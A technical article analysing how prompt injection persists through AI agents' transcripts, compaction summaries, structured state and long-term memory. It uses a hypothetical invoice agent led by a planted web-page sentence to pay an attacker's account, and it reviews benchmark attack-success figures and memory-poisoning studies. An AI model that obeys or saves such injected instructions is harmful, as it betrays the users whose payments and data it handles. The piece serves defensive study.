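# Prompt injection through conversation history: what full transcripts, summaries and structured state let through

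## How an agent's history becomes its next prompt

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, and the software does something neither its operator nor its user asked for. The attack matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a payment system. An agent works from a record of what has happened so far. If hostile text gets into that record, the model reads it again at later steps, and sometimes in later sessions.

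Developers routinely replace old parts of the record with something shorter, because long records are expensive and eventually stop fitting into the model's input. A shorter record might also be safer, since it has fewer places for an attacker's sentence to survive, but this needs testing. A language model usually does the shortening, and it can keep the attacker's sentence or drop one the agent needs.

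### A model keeps nothing between calls

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), produces more tokens, and keeps nothing afterwards. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's basic programming interface as stateless, meaning the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. Developers may include "synthetic" assistant messages, which the model never produced, and the model has no memory to check them against.

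According to OpenAI's documentation on conversation state, each request is likewise independent. Both companies can store the conversation on their own servers, OpenAI for 30 days by default and Anthropic in beta threads that expire after five idle minutes. This saves the developer some work, but the model must still process the old text, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in a stored chain as input.

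So the harness, the software around a model that builds its input, runs its tools and stores its records, has to keep the history. The context is all the text that the harness gives the model for one step, including instructions, history, tool results and the current request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex builds this context. It is a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight the item should carry. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The list starts with the operator's instructions, the tool definitions, a message about what the shell tool may touch, any instructions from the user's own files, and a note of the current folder, followed by the user's request. The model then either answers or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, Codex runs the tool, appends the call and its output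 to the list, and sends the list again.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, write this loop in symbols. Let Iₜ be the agent's state at round t, Rₜ the model's reply, and Eₜ the results of the tools that the reply called for. Then, as long as everything fits,

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {Rₜ} ∪ Eₜ

where I₀ holds the operator's fixed instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's first message. Nothing in this rule removes an item. Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Goose follow the same core design, according to Tirmazi and colleagues, and a single user message can set off dozens of rounds.

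Leaving old items unchanged also saves money, because the server can reuse earlier computation only where the beginning of the context matches exactly. Codex therefore keeps the previous context as an exact prefix of the next one. Bolin explains that when the user changes the agent's permissions partway through, Codex adds a new message instead of editing the old one. A web page that the agent fetched at step 2 is therefore still in the context at step 40, unedited, unless something shortens the history.

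Some harnesses also load long-term memory, which consists of notes, summaries or files stored before the session began. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads a project instruction file and its automatic memory before the user types anything.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is direct when the user's input overrides the operator's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker's text arrives in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker needs access only to that content and not to the agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points to tool results as an effective route for indirect injection.

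SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has a known fix. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values so that the database can never interpret a value as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting the same fix for language models. David C argues that there is no such separation to enforce inside a model, where there is "only ever 'next token'". The model continues the text so far, and that text includes both the operator's rules and a stranger's web page. David C concludes that developers may never fully remove prompt injection and should design systems assuming that some of it will get through.

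The harness labels each part of the context as system, user or tool text, and developers train models to give some labels more authority than others. OpenAI has worked on this under the name Instruction Hierarchy, but still calls robustness to prompt injection "a hard, open problem".

Role labels fall short partly because of what happens inside the model, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the wording never changed, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening, with its labels removed or changed. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning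 when the labels were missing, and even when every label marked them as user input.

Ye and colleagues studied one open model, gpt-oss-20b, in detail and report the same pattern in others. Their explanation is that a model identifies who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, which the attacker controls even though the harness controls the labels. A harness can therefore keep a perfect record of provenance (whether each piece of text came from the operator, the user, a tool or an outside source) and the model still won't reliably act on it. Rewriting the history can also remove the labels altogether.

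### Three kinds of record

A **full transcript** is a word-for-word record of every message and tool result so far. The loop produces one by default.

A **summary** is free-form prose that a model writes to replace older history. It can include anything, in any wording, and the model that reads it later usually cannot see the original history.

**Structured state** is a record made of named fields with fixed types, such as an amount, a date or one of a few permitted values. Its schema defines those fields and types. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends passing data between an agent's stages in this form, with fixed schemas and required field names, because attackers can use free-form text to smuggle instructions from one stage to the next. OpenAI writes that this will "eliminate freeform channels". That is true of a field that accepts only a date, but a "notes" field that accepts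 any text is still a freeform channel.

A record with headings is still a summary for security purposes if the sections under them hold ordinary sentences. That test applies to Gemini CLI, which asks its model for an XML snapshot of the session, and to Claude Code, whose version Anthropic describes as a "structured summary". Harnesses also mix the kinds of record, most often by keeping recent messages word for word and summarising the older ones.

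### How compaction works

Compaction means replacing older history with something shorter when the context grows too long. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, which is now a million for many of Anthropic's models. A context can also be too long well before it reaches that limit, because a model's reasoning tends to get worse as its input grows, an effect called "context rot".

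Most harnesses start compaction at a fixed fraction of the context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) puts the usual figure at 90 to 95%. Inspect, a testing harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, defaults to 90% (UK AISI, *Compaction*). Other systems start at a set number of tokens. For Claude models on Amazon's cloud, the default trigger is 150,000 tokens and the minimum is 50,000 (AWS, *Compaction*). Users can also start compaction by hand, and in Claude Code they can add an instruction about what the summary should focus on.

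The usual method is self-summarisation. As Salle and colleagues describe it, the harness adds a message requesting a summary of the model's work so far, then opens a fresh context with the operator's instructions, the summary and a request to continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that runs on the company's servers. Once the input passes a threshold, the model writes a summary into a special block, and on later requests the server drops every message before that block. In both versions, the model that writes the summary has just read the whole transcript, including any hostile text in it.

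Anthropic says that after summarizing a conversation, Claude Code reloads most of its startup files and rereads up to five files it read or edited during the session, choosing the most recently modified. It restores only the path of a file longer than 5,000 tokens, but includes the content of shorter files. A hostile sentence in a shorter file would therefore return even if the summary had left it out.

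Some harnesses remove old items instead of rewriting the history. Tirmazi and colleagues divide compaction into selection, which keeps a subset of the existing items, and generation, which may produce text that appears in none of them. Clearing old tool results is a simple form of selection. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a rule that clears the oldest results first and leaves a placeholder. Anthropic presents this as a way to drop results the agent can fetch again. Salle and colleagues built a version into OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It keeps the last exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. It blanks older outputs but keeps each tool's name and arguments, and it runs only if it would free at least 20,000 tokens.

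Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, choose which old messages to keep by scoring each one on how much attention the model gave it earlier and how well it matches the new request. Their method keeps every message from the user.

The two families affect an attacker differently. Selection copies text from the history, so an injected sentence either appears word for word or not at all. A summary can reword the injected sentence, and it can also contain a sentence that nobody wrote.

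Harnesses often keep the full history on disk but usually do not reread it because of the cost. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary. Rewriting that summary from the full history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $8 for reading and $5 for writing, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. An agent cannot do that for every request, so it carries the existing summary forward, and the next compaction summarises that summary.

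The operator also cannot always inspect the result. An early version of Codex used a readable summary, but Bolin describes a newer method in which OpenAI's server returns an encrypted item, which OpenAI calls opaque and "not intended to be human-interpretable". Anyone who wants to know whether an injected sentence survived in that item has to infer it from what the agent does next.

### One invoice in three records

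Suppose that an assistant pays supplier invoices for a small company. At step 2 it reads a supplier's web page that contains a sentence planted by an attacker. At step 6 it pays. Just before the payment, an extract from the full transcript would hold these entries (with the attacker's sentence in paraphrase):

| Step | Origin | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Request to pay invoice TP-2207 from Tarn Paper and file the receipt. Standing rule: ask before paying any account the company has not used before. |
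| 2 | Tool result, supplier's web page | Delivery times and opening hours, then a sentence that tells the reader to send later payments to an account ending 9035. |
| 3 | Tool result, invoice file | £1,840, due 12 December, payable to the account ending 4471. |
| 4 | Tool result, delivery record | All the paper on the invoice has arrived. |
| 5 | User | Approval of the amount. |

A standing rule is an instruction meant to hold for the rest of a session or longer. Here the record contains the full text of both the rule and the attack, each labeled with its origin.

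If the harness compacts the history after step 5, the model might write this 60-word summary:

> The user asked the agent to pay invoice TP-2207 from Tarn Paper, for £1,840, due 12 December. The delivery record matches the invoice, and the user approved the amount. The invoice lists the account ending 4471. According to the supplier's page, later payments should go to the account ending 9035. The agent still has to make the payment and file the receipt with the invoice.

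The summary reads like a competent handover note, which makes its errors easy to miss. It presents a stranger's command as background information about the supplier and omits the user's rule about new accounts. Another summary of the same history might drop the command and keep the rule, and nothing in the method determines which version the agent gets.

As structured state, the history shrinks to a handful of values:

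| Field | Permitted values | Value |
|---|---|---|
| invoice_id | two letters, a hyphen, four digits | TP-2207 |
| amount_pence | whole number | 184000 |
| due_date | date | 2026-12-12 |
| account_ending | four digits | 4471 |
| delivery | matched, mismatched or unchecked | matched |
| amount_approved | true or false | true |
| ask_before_new_account | true or false | true |

Structured state cannot carry the attacker's sentence, because no field would accept a sentence. But 9035 fits the account field just as well as 4471 does, so the protection depends on which sources the harness allows to fill that field, and the types do not determine that. The schema also leaves out any kind of information its designer did not foresee. If Tarn Paper really had announced on its website that it was closing early for the holidays, there would be no field to record the announcement.

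### How researchers score an attack

Two numbers recur in the research. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. In the invoice example, the attack succeeds if money goes to the account ending 9035. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks, such as paying Tarn Paper the right amount, that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.

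The two numbers need to be read together, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero. This is especially important with shortened records, since an agent whose record omits half of its task may fail to carry out the attacker's goal simply because it fails at most things.

Many of these measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced. It gives an agent simulated tools and data in four settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. The first version had 97 user tasks. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gave 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900. One banking task, paying a bill stored in a text file, resembles the invoice example.

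The benchmark plants the attacker's text inside realistic content, such as the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to check whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo's tasks are short by current standards. In the first version, they involved at most about 7,000 tokens of data and 4,000 tokens of tool descriptions, far fewer than would make a coding agent compact its history. An ordinary AgentDojo run therefore tests an agent that works from its full transcript. Researchers who want to use it to test summaries or structured state have to add that step themselves.

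## Why injected text gets repeated chances in a full transcript

A full transcript only grows, because each round's context is the previous round's context plus the latest action and result. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTSYS* that if a tool returns hostile text in one round, the model reads that text when it chooses its next action, and again before every later action until the task ends.

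In the invoice example, the supplier's web page arrives at step 2. The attacker's sentence stays in the context, so the agent reads it four times: when it opens the invoice, checks the delivery record, asks the user to approve the amount and pays.

How much the repetition helps depends on what the attacker wants. An instruction to email a file to an outsider can work at any step, so each reading is another opportunity. A false account number is useless until the agent is about to pay. Earlier readings do little for that attacker, who mainly needs the number to be in the context when the payment comes up, and a full transcript guarantees that.

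### The repeated-chances formula

Suppose that every reading gives the attacker the same probability of success, p, and that the readings are independent, like rolls of a die. The model resists all n readings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reading independently gives the attacker a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 40% after ten readings, because 0.95¹⁰ is roughly 0.60. After forty readings, which is not unusual for a coding agent, it is 87%.

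These numbers are probably too high, because the readings are not independent. The model, the hostile text and most of the surrounding context are the same each time, so a model that ignored the text at step 3 will probably ignore it at step 4 for the same reasons. The transcript may also help, since it now shows the agent reading the hostile text and carrying on with the user's task.

Suppose the attack works half the time in one case out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate for a single reading is still 5%. Over ten readings, the attack almost always succeeds at least once in the vulnerable cases and never in the others, so the overall rate is just under 10%, a quarter of the 40% the formula predicts. If the first reading determined the outcome in every case, the rate over ten readings would stay at 5%. The true rate is therefore between 5% and 40%, unless something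 makes later readings more dangerous than earlier ones.

### What p looks like for current models

The size of p depends heavily on the model and even more on the attacker. Some of the most detailed figures come from system cards, the reports on testing and safety that developers publish with their models. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results on a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. From the attacks submitted to its public competitions, the firm picked 1,804 that worked well across different models. The benchmark's 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once in 1.0%. The success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and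 between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

Each attempt in these tests is a new try by the attacker, who may change the wording, whereas an agent that rereads its transcript sees the same wording each time. Attempts should therefore be closer to independent than readings are. If the formula overstates the effect of repeated attempts, it should overstate the effect of repeated readings even more.

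The formula overstates the effect of repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan figures for an older Claude model, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 in computer use without safeguards. The last column below shows the formula's result for each model's single-attempt rate.

| Model | Source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
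|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

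Rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1, but not for the others. A better explanation is that a few scenarios are much weaker than the rest. In a separate computer-use test of Opus 5, Anthropic found 5 successes in 2,800 attempts, and all five came from one of the 14 scenarios. Five successes spread at random would usually fall in four or five different scenarios.

All the Gray Swan benchmark figures are for prewritten attacks. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade then makes 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The newest version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5.

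Fable 5.1's 56.87% mostly reflects its fallback to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a cybersecurity classifier that sends suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, and in this test it sent about 64% of them there. Every successful attack came from a response by Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. Anthropic also points out that Shade practises on the same scenarios used to score it, which real attackers can't normally do. Turning on Anthropic's probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts, reduced the rate to 12.80%.

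Even without an adaptive attacker, the measured attack success rate depends on which attacks are used. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's later card adds nine scenarios and 670 attacks and reports a rate of 4.8% for the same model.

OpenAI's figures come from its own test environments, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August 2026 update put the average success rate of indirect injection against GPT-5.6 Sol at 3.77%. Direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI reported results for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, differently. VentureBeat notes that the GPT-5.5 card covers only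 known attacks on connectors (links to outside services) and gives a robustness score, where higher is better.

At p = 0.1%, the formula caps the attacker's chance of success at about 4% after forty readings. At 3.77%, the limit is 32% after ten readings and nearly 80% after forty. Once p is well above half, the first reading will usually be enough, so persistence adds little. Rereading is therefore most worrying for models between these extremes, where a single reading usually fails but succeeds often enough for repeated readings to add substantial risk.

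### Success by round of injection

Wen and colleagues studied repetition within a single run, using an undefended agent on AgentDojo. They grouped the attacks by the number of tool calls in the task and by the round in which hostile text first arrived. Their main experiments use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Task length | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
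|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 calls | 15.87% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 calls | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | – |
| 4 calls | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

In four-call tasks, an injection in the first round succeeded about four times as often as one in the second and ten times as often as one in the third. Wen and colleagues argue that early injections get more chances to work because they stay in the context and the model keeps reprocessing them. Their defence, AgentSys, therefore keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's context.

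Persistence would produce this pattern, but so would other things. An injection that arrives late leaves the agent fewer steps to act in. If the attacker's goal takes two tool calls, such as finding a file and then sending it, an agent with one call left can't finish the job, however persuasive the text is. The table also shows the round in which the text arrived, not when the agent obeyed it. If most of the first-round successes came at the next step, later readings contributed nothing to those successes.

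The number of remaining chances can't by itself explain the success rates in the table, because attacks with the same number of calls left after the injection succeed at very different rates. The three groups with one call left have success rates of 15.87%, 35.00% and 5.88%, and the two groups with two calls left have rates of 40.26% and 15.38%. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ. A task in which the agent reads a hostile file first may have a different setting and attacker goal from one in which it reads the file third.

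Some of the groups may also be very small. A rate of 15.38% could be as few as 2 successes in 13, and 5.88% could be 1 in 17. If the groups are that small, the drop from the second round to the third in four-call tasks could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues also sort attacks by their *earliest* injection, so some attacks in the first column may have delivered hostile text again in later rounds. That is a different advantage from having one copy persist.

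A cleaner experiment would plant the same text in the same task, then compare a harness that keeps the text with one that deletes it after the model reads it once. Any difference in the injection's success rate would be due to the text staying in the transcript.

Wen and colleagues also charted attack success by task length, but they weighted each rate by the share of tasks with that length. A tall bar can therefore mean that attacks often succeed at that length or that the length is common. For the undefended agent, the chart peaks at 9.22% for tasks with two calls, which they interpret as evidence of an optimal length for attacks. Suppose that attacks succeed in 30% of two-call tasks, which make up 30% of the benchmark, and in 60% of five-call tasks, which make up 10%. The two-call bar would be 9% and the five-call bar 6%, even though attacks succeed twice as often in the five-call tasks.

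The same weighting undermines a claim about ordinary performance. Wen and colleagues report that the undefended agent's utility falls from 44.46% on tasks of up to three calls to 19.08% on longer ones, which they call a 57% decline. The two numbers add up to 63.54%, exactly the agent's benign utility across all tasks. They are parts of one total, so the number for longer tasks would be smaller if the benchmark had fewer of them.

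The chart and the table don't fit together either. In the table, no group of attacks on two-call tasks succeeds more than 15.87% of the time. To contribute the chart's 9.22 percentage points, such tasks would have to make up at least 58% of the benchmark, yet Wen and colleagues put the median task at three calls. They probably measured length by the calls a task requires in one place and by the calls the agent made in the other. If the table uses the calls made, that may explain the zeros at the end of each row, because an agent that obeyed text in its last tool result would usually need to make another call, and that result would no longer be the last.

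The measurement is therefore decent evidence that early injections do better on this benchmark. It is much weaker evidence about why.

### Length without an attacker

The formula uses a fixed p, but p could change as the transcript grows, since two studies that used no injected text found that length alone affects how well models keep to their rules.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials of a scripted conversation with 12 models. At turn 2, an agent debugging a web application reads a policy file containing eight formatting rules. Three are requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five are prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At some turn from 5 to 25, the user asks for a long report on the incident, and a script checks the report against every rule.

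Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet point ban fell from 60% to 10% over the same turns. An operator who checked only for the incident number would have missed the decline.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions in general weaken with depth while requirements hold, but the results don't support so broad a claim. Only four of the 12 models have results broken down by rule, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, broke the bullet-point rule just twice in 363 trials. In Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron, compliance with the other four prohibitions never fell below 90%, so the decline is mainly in the bullet-point rule. Mistral's compliance also fell on code blocks. Not every requirement held, either. Qwen was supposed to end each response with a fixed marker,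 but did so less than half the time at every depth.

It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from length, because an agent that used bullet points at turn 10 still has them in its transcript at turn 16 as an example to follow. Gamage acknowledges that this may inflate the failure rates.

A comparison at a single depth avoids some of that problem. Gamage repeated the trials with 20 extra tool definitions in the context, totaling about 10,000 tokens. At turn 5, this lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point instruction from 73% to 50%. Across the trials, the amount of text predicted failure, but the number of turns did not. The kind of text also mattered. When Gamage replaced the cloud-computing tool definitions with slightly longer neutral ones, most or all of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B disappeared.

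The rule was in the context, word for word, in every one of these trials, so a model can stop following a rule even when compaction hasn't deleted it. In the invoice example, the user's rule about unfamiliar accounts might carry less weight at step 40 than at step 6, which would make a later reading of the attacker's sentence more dangerous than an earlier one. This is not established, though. Gamage tested formatting rules and says that whether security rules decay at the same rate is untested. The rules also came from a file the agent read, not from the operator's own instructions, which models may follow more reliably. The attacker's sentence may also lose influence as it ages. Gamage suggests that requirements may survive partly because the model's context keeps showing it following them, which would not help an injected command that the agent has never obeyed.

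Much longer contexts have less predictable effects. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that a user asks an agent to carry out with tools. They chose the easiest version of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions, so that failures would be due to length and not difficulty. Then they padded the context with random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks, adding up to 200,000 tokens, and 800,000 in one test.

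With random padding placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, to either about 10%, according to Hadeliya and colleagues' abstract, or half the starting rate, according to their results. GPT-5 refused at a consistently high rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding and then more often as it approached its maximum context length.

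These changes in refusal rates don't translate directly into more or less harm. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but by then it could not complete the harmless tasks either. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its new refusals may have been due to confusion rather than caution. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect this too, and question whether refusal rate is a good measure of safety in long contexts. The malicious party in AgentHarm is also the user, so these results don't measure how often injections succeed, and a block of random tokens is a poor imitation of an agent's working history.

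The position of the padding may matter more for injection. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance fell faster when the padding came after the task description, separating the instructions from the point where the model had to act on them. If injected instructions fade with distance in the same way, the model will read text injected early the most times, but each reading will probably have less effect than the last.

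## Injected text that is saved and returns in later sessions

When a session ends, its context disappears, along with any hostile text in it. Long-term memory weakens that protection. If an agent saves an attacker's sentence from a web page in a note or file, the harness can load it days later into an unrelated session, with no further action by the attacker. The closest parallel in older software is stored cross-site scripting, in which someone posts malicious code on a website, in a comment for example, and the site delivers it to every later visitor.

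### The four stages

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the attack into four stages. In the first, injection, hostile text reaches the agent. In the second, persistence, some version of the text, often reworded, enters storage that outlasts the session. In the third, loading, that version enters the context of a later session. In the fourth, an effect on behaviour, the agent does something the attacker wanted.

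Suppose the assistant in the invoice example keeps notes on suppliers. In December it reads the planted sentence on Tarn Paper's web page and saves a note that the supplier now takes payments at the account ending 9035. It still pays the December invoice correctly. In January the user asks it to pay the next invoice, and the assistant consults its note and sends the money to the attacker. Tarn Paper may have removed the planted sentence from its website weeks earlier, but the false account details are still in the assistant's notes, with nothing to show that they came from a stranger.

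An attack has to get through every stage, so the rates multiply:

P(whole attack) = P(saved) × P(loaded, if saved) × P(acted on, if loaded)

Researchers deliver the hostile text themselves, so injection always succeeds in their tests and its factor in the formula is 1. The second and third factors are conditional rates, which count only cases that passed the previous stage. If an agent obeys 90% of the hostile notes it loads but saves only 1% of hostile sentences, the whole attack works less than 1% of the time. Two of the benchmarks below most prominently report the rate for a single stage, which is easy to mistake for the rate of the whole attack.

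Whether saved text enters a later session depends mainly on the kind of memory that holds it. A harness loads some files in every session, such as Claude Code's project instructions. It searches other memory and adds only the entries that match the current request to the context. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes the always-loaded kind in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. OpenClaw loads all its persistent files at the start of a session and can rewrite them, so one bad edit affects every later session until somebody removes it.

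### XSPI-Bench

Xie and colleagues measured each stage separately with XSPI-Bench, a benchmark of 486 cases in shopping, travel and finance. The agent resembles OpenClaw and has a memory, a folder of files and 14 tools. The researchers ran it with GLM-5.1, GPT-5-mini, MiniMax-M2.7, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the first session, the agent receives a request containing the attacker's text and may update its storage. The researchers then discard the conversation, keep the storage, and open a new session with an innocent request. They ran every case three times.

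| Stage | Average rate | Most common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | 77.4% of attempts | The agent refused (71.3% of failures) |
| Loaded | 86.3% of saved cases | The agent never searched its memory (79.4%) |
| Acted on | 64.6% of loaded cases | The agent kept to its existing criteria (52.7%) |
| Whole attack | 41.9% of attempts | |

Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives 0.774 × 0.863 × 0.646 = 43.2%, slightly more than the measured 41.9%. The three rates multiply to the whole-attack rate for any single model, but not after averaging over models, because the models that save the hostile text most often tend to act on it least often. On shopping tasks, GLM-5.1 saved the text only 37.0% of the time but acted on it every time it was in the context. Llama-3.1-8B saved it 96.3% of the time but acted on it in only 39.6% of the cases where it was in the context. Their whole-attack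 rates were fairly close, at 34.6% and 28.4%.

The attacker's goal affected the success rate much more than the domain did. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded from start to finish 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attacks that changed an action and 6.8% for attacks that changed a preference. Xie and colleagues attribute this to how much each goal has to override. An agent usually has nothing to check a stored fact against, so it uses the fact. A planted preference has to compete with the agent's existing criteria. If the user asks for the cheapest flight, the agent will choose by price despite a saved note favouring one airline. The thief in the invoice example would therefore have a better chance by presenting the new account number as a fact about the supplier.

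The finer breakdowns are rough. Rates for a single model, goal and domain mostly move in steps of a ninth, which suggests that each is based on nine cases. GPT-5-mini's overall rate for finance is 41.9%, although its rates for the three goals are 55.6%, 0% and 8.3%. The overall rate counts only valid attempts, so it can be this high only if many runs on the two harder goals were invalid and excluded.

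A more important limit is that the hostile text arrives in the user's request. That request carries more authority than a web page, so an agent would probably save less of the hostile text it read on a page than the 77.4% saved here.

### Whether the agent saves the text

Estimates of how often agents save hostile text range from almost never to almost always. Much of this variation depends on who decides what to save and whether the user has invited the agent to save anything.

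In some systems the harness saves a record of every session automatically. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five such memory systems in *MemoryDojo*. They chained AgentDojo tasks into 155 runs of up to 60 sessions, and each memory system processed the sessions as they ended. In each run they attached a hostile instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session. Their main model was GPT-5.6 Luna. In runs that stayed within one domain, four of the systems saved some version of the instruction at least 97% of the time. The fifth, Mem0, uses a model to extract facts from the session and saved the instruction in 60.75% of runs.

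Other agents choose what to save, often under vague instructions to keep whatever seems relevant. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) built MPBench and used it to test two of these agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases with one model, GPT-OSS-120B. The average "attack success rate" they report, 50.46%, is only the share of cases in which the hostile instruction entered memory. Hermes saved the instruction in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%. They attribute the difference to Hermes's looser rules for saving and to the way it condenses memory once it passes 2,200 characters.

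How often OpenClaw saved injected text depended on the wording. It saved 18.25% of direct commands to remember something, but 67.89% of instructions that used an ordinary "yes" from the user as their trigger. It saved only 8.33% of false statements written as plain background information, while Hermes saved 64.50% of them. Some of the other attacks used the summary that an agent writes at compaction as a way into memory.

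Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, report even higher rates for agents that choose what to save. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 288 cases. In 192 of the cases, the hostile text came from outside content, such as an imported expense file with an extra rule about where to send reimbursements. The agents saved the injected rule in 75% to 92% of those runs. But the user's task told the agent to adopt the workflow conventions it found, so the user had more or less asked for the rule. The agent also got a second prompt if the rule didn't enter memory the first time.

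In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. In early trials, they tried to make the agents overwrite their own trusted files with instructions from outside content, but this rarely worked. They don't report a success rate, and they then planted the hostile text by hand.

A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that newer models don't explain the difference. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5, a later model than any that Gadgil and colleagues used, on shopping pages where a seller's image asked the agent to remember to rank a product first. After one exposure and no second prompt, the agent saved the rule 52.50% of the time. It saved the rule 60.00% of the time when the same request appeared as text. The target may better explain the difference. Gadgil and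 colleagues aimed at instruction files, which hold the user's own rules, while Wang and colleagues counted anything that reached the agent's ordinary memory. An agent may well guard instruction files more carefully than ordinary memory.

Scanning incoming text for injections misses many attacks at this stage. Xie and colleagues tried four open-source detectors, and the best flagged 14.8% of the attacks in the first session and 36.2% when the saved text came back in the second. PromptArmor, the most accurate detector in MPBench, uses a model with 70 billion parameters. It caught 84.44% of attacks with an explicit command or trigger but only 42.50% of those written to pass as ordinary information. The second kind is harder to detect because a false statement, such as one about a supplier's bank account, often contains nothing suspicious.

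### Whether the text comes back

In XSPI-Bench, the hostile text came back every time when memory was always loaded, and about half the time when the agent had to search for it. When it didn't come back, the reason was mostly that the agent never ran a search, so part of the protection is luck. An agent that searched its memory more diligently would do its job better but would also be easier to attack.

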